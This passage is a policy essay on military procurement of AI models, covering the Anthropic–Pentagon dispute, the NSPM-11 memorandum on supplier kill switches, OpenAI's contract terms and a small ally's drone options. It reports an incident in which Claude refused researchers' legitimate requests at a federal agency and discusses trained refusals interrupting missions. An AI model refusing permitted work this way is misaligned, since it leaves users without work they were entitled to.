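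Contractors can lose access to a model even when it was developed in their own country. In 2026, American defence contractors had to stop using Claude for some or all of their Pentagon work because of a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the American company that develops it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that some contractors had delivered products created with Anthropic's technology "to various degrees". A contractor without generation records would struggle to identify those products.

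Excluding models from hostile states is a sensible default, particularly for the United States, which has strong models of its own and so loses little. A ministry should apply this rule most strictly to software it cannot fully specify. Requiring a domestic model is harder to justify for a state whose own models are poor.

### NSPM-11 and the power to switch off

The demand that no supplier limit a lawful military use is about who controls the software after the government has bought it. NSPM-11, a White House memorandum from June 2026, makes a version of this demand official policy. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. They must also ensure that neither can disable, degrade or materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval.

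The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* takes the clause to mean that a company needs approval before it disables, degrades or modifies a system. The wording also allows a stricter reading, in which companies can get approval only for modifications and may not have the power to disable a system at all.

As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum also requires faster procurement of models from several suppliers. This may reduce dependence more than the rule on ending contracts, because the government can turn to another supplier if one refuses.

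The clause applies differently to a model that runs in the system and a model that wrote its code. If a language model in a targeting platform runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier could stop it in the middle of an operation. If the same model wrote the boundary module, withdrawing the model would not affect drones in flight, because the module is a finished program. The contractor would lose its usual means of changing the module, which is a maintenance problem. The clause covers AI systems, so it probably does not cover the module, even if the drone's maker has built in a way to disable it remotely. A ministry should extend the clause to all safety-critical software.

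### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known conflict over such limits began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible.

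On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He warned that the Pentagon might otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The company refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

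Anthropic could not switch off the model it supplied to the Pentagon. The court found that Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for requests, but it could not block any of them, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

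Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled largely for Anthropic. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. It also found that the company did not meet the procurement law's definition of a supply chain risk, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

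On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas this act covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought the act did require it.

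The majority also treated the model's training as a possible means of control. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, but *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This reasoning could apply to any AI supplier, and in the California case the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

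The appeals court also cited an incident in which Claude refused researchers' requests at a federal agency. The California court examined what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had helped resolve the problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the military version, but it shows that a trained refusal can interrupt legitimate work.

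On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

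In the meantime, the California injunction protects Anthropic from the broader ban, while the Pentagon can still exclude its products from defence contracts. Contractors' obligations are less clear. In April, before either court's main ruling, MeriTalk reported that they could not use Claude in their Pentagon work. Mondaq, writing after the September ruling, says they must remove it only when a contracting officer gives specific written direction. A contractor whose boundary module came from Claude should request that direction and ask whether it covers finished code or only further use of the model.

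### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the night Anthropic's deadline expired. The contract language it published soon afterwards permits use of its models for "all lawful purposes". It also bars the Pentagon from using them to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, the two sides added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

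Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have applied regardless of the Pentagon's rules, while OpenAI's depends largely on them. Since Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, OpenAI's limit may rule out very little that the Pentagon could otherwise approve. OpenAI said that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at the time, so that a later change would not loosen the limit. The White House has since ordered an update to the directive.

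OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud and keep control of its own safety systems. This gives it a technical power that Anthropic lacked, because it might be able to use those systems to block a request. This arrangement seems hard to reconcile with the supplier clause in NSPM-11, which came three months later, unless the government has approved it or the contract has changed.

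Neither company's published limit makes clear whether a coding model may write weapons software. A contract could prohibit Claude from choosing targets aboard a drone, from writing the program that chooses them, or from writing the boundary module. Anthropic's concern about reliability applies best to choosing targets aboard the drone, because engineers can check code that Claude writes before a drone runs it. Prohibiting Claude from writing the boundary module could even make the drone less safe. A ministry should ask for separate terms for using a model as part of a weapon and using one to write the weapon's software.

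### Private rule over public force, or a useful check

The argument against supplier limits is about who may decide how a state uses force:

1. In a democracy, officials who answer to voters should decide which lawful uses of force to make.
2. A supplier that can forbid or block a lawful use takes part in that decision.
3. A supplier does not answer to voters.
4. So no supplier should have that power.

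Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful uses. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, took a similar view in April, when the appeals court refused to suspend the designation of Anthropic during the case. MeriTalk reports that he said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

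Ukraine has already faced this problem. In September 2022, Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships, saying he feared making his company complicit in a major escalation. Even if he was right, a foreign businessman had decided whether an elected government could carry out an attack on an invader's navy.

Supporters of supplier limits can answer that this argument relies too heavily on the word "lawful". The government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, and courts almost never examine the conduct of war. The law may also have gaps because legislators have not kept up with technology. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and much surveillance law dates from a time when nobody could analyse millions of people's records cheaply. A supplier's refusal can at least make the issue public,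 as Anthropic's did.

This check is weak, however. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed its terms, and a competitor signed within hours. A company can also abandon its principles when it needs money, or apply them to a government whose politics its owners dislike. Citizens who welcome one company's limit on surveillance might object if another refused to help defend an ally. Legislation would be a better way to fill gaps in the law, because it binds every supplier and voters can change it.

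The argument against limits also treats several different powers as if they were the same. A supplier that refuses to sell leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. A supplier that sells on published terms lets the government decide before anyone depends on the product. A model trained to refuse some requests may surprise an operator in the middle of a mission, unless testers have already looked for such refusals. A remote switch lets the supplier intervene when it would do the most harm. The case against private control is overwhelming for the remote switch, strong for model refusals that nobody has tested for, and weak for a supplier's refusal to sell.

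A ministry should reject any remote switch and any update it has not approved, and should test the software for refusals before fielding it. It can accept limits that both sides agree on in advance if it has another supplier for the excluded uses. When a company says its model is not reliable enough for a task, the ministry should ask for the evidence, as it would if an aircraft maker set a maximum speed. If it uses the model anyway, a named official should accept the risk. The government can decline to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes, but punishing the company for stating them would discourage other suppliers from disclosing what their products cannot do.

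### The options of a small ally

These recommendations assume a state with several suppliers to choose from. Consider an ally of three million people that can build neither a coding model nor an aircraft. Its main options for acquiring armed drones are:

| Option | Can it inspect and change the code? | Who could cut it off? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete drone from a large ally | Usually not | The maker or its government | It waits for others to correct faults |
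| Foreign drone with an open interface and the ally's own boundary module | Only the module | The maker, for everything else | It needs a small expert team |
| Joint programme with other small states | Yes, if each state gets a full copy and a signing key | Foreign parts suppliers | Partners may disagree and delay changes |
| Bought aircraft with open-source software and a downloaded coding model | Yes | Parts suppliers, but nobody can withdraw the code | It has to do all the checking itself |

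A complete drone is the quickest option to field, and a large ally may have tested it far better than a small state could. But the small state then depends on a foreign government as well as a company. The United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, although no supplier had objected. US export rules also generally require American approval before an ally passes military software to a third country, so even an ally that has the source code may not fully control it.

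In principle, open-source software and a downloaded model give an ally the most freedom. But an enemy can study the same public code, and several of the strongest downloadable models come from China. The ally could choose a European model instead, even if that meant accepting a weaker one. It would still lack engineers to verify the resulting software, and unchecked software would give it very little useful control.

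Buying a foreign drone with an open interface and writing the boundary module at home seems the best compromise. The module controls whether the drone stays out of the ally's own towns, and it is small enough for a few people to understand completely. If the team of ten engineers costs $1.5 million a year, five small states could share it for $300,000 each. They could also share test results and bargain together for source access to the mission software. RUSI warns that different nations' algorithms may interpret the same information differently, so the partners would need to test their drones together.

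The ally should find out how dependent it is on the maker before it signs a large order. It could cut a few drones off from the maker's servers and staff for 90 days, then have its own team change the approved area, replace the signing keys, correct a clock deliberately set to an out-of-date time, and fly the drones. Whatever the team cannot do without calling the maker belongs in the contract negotiations.
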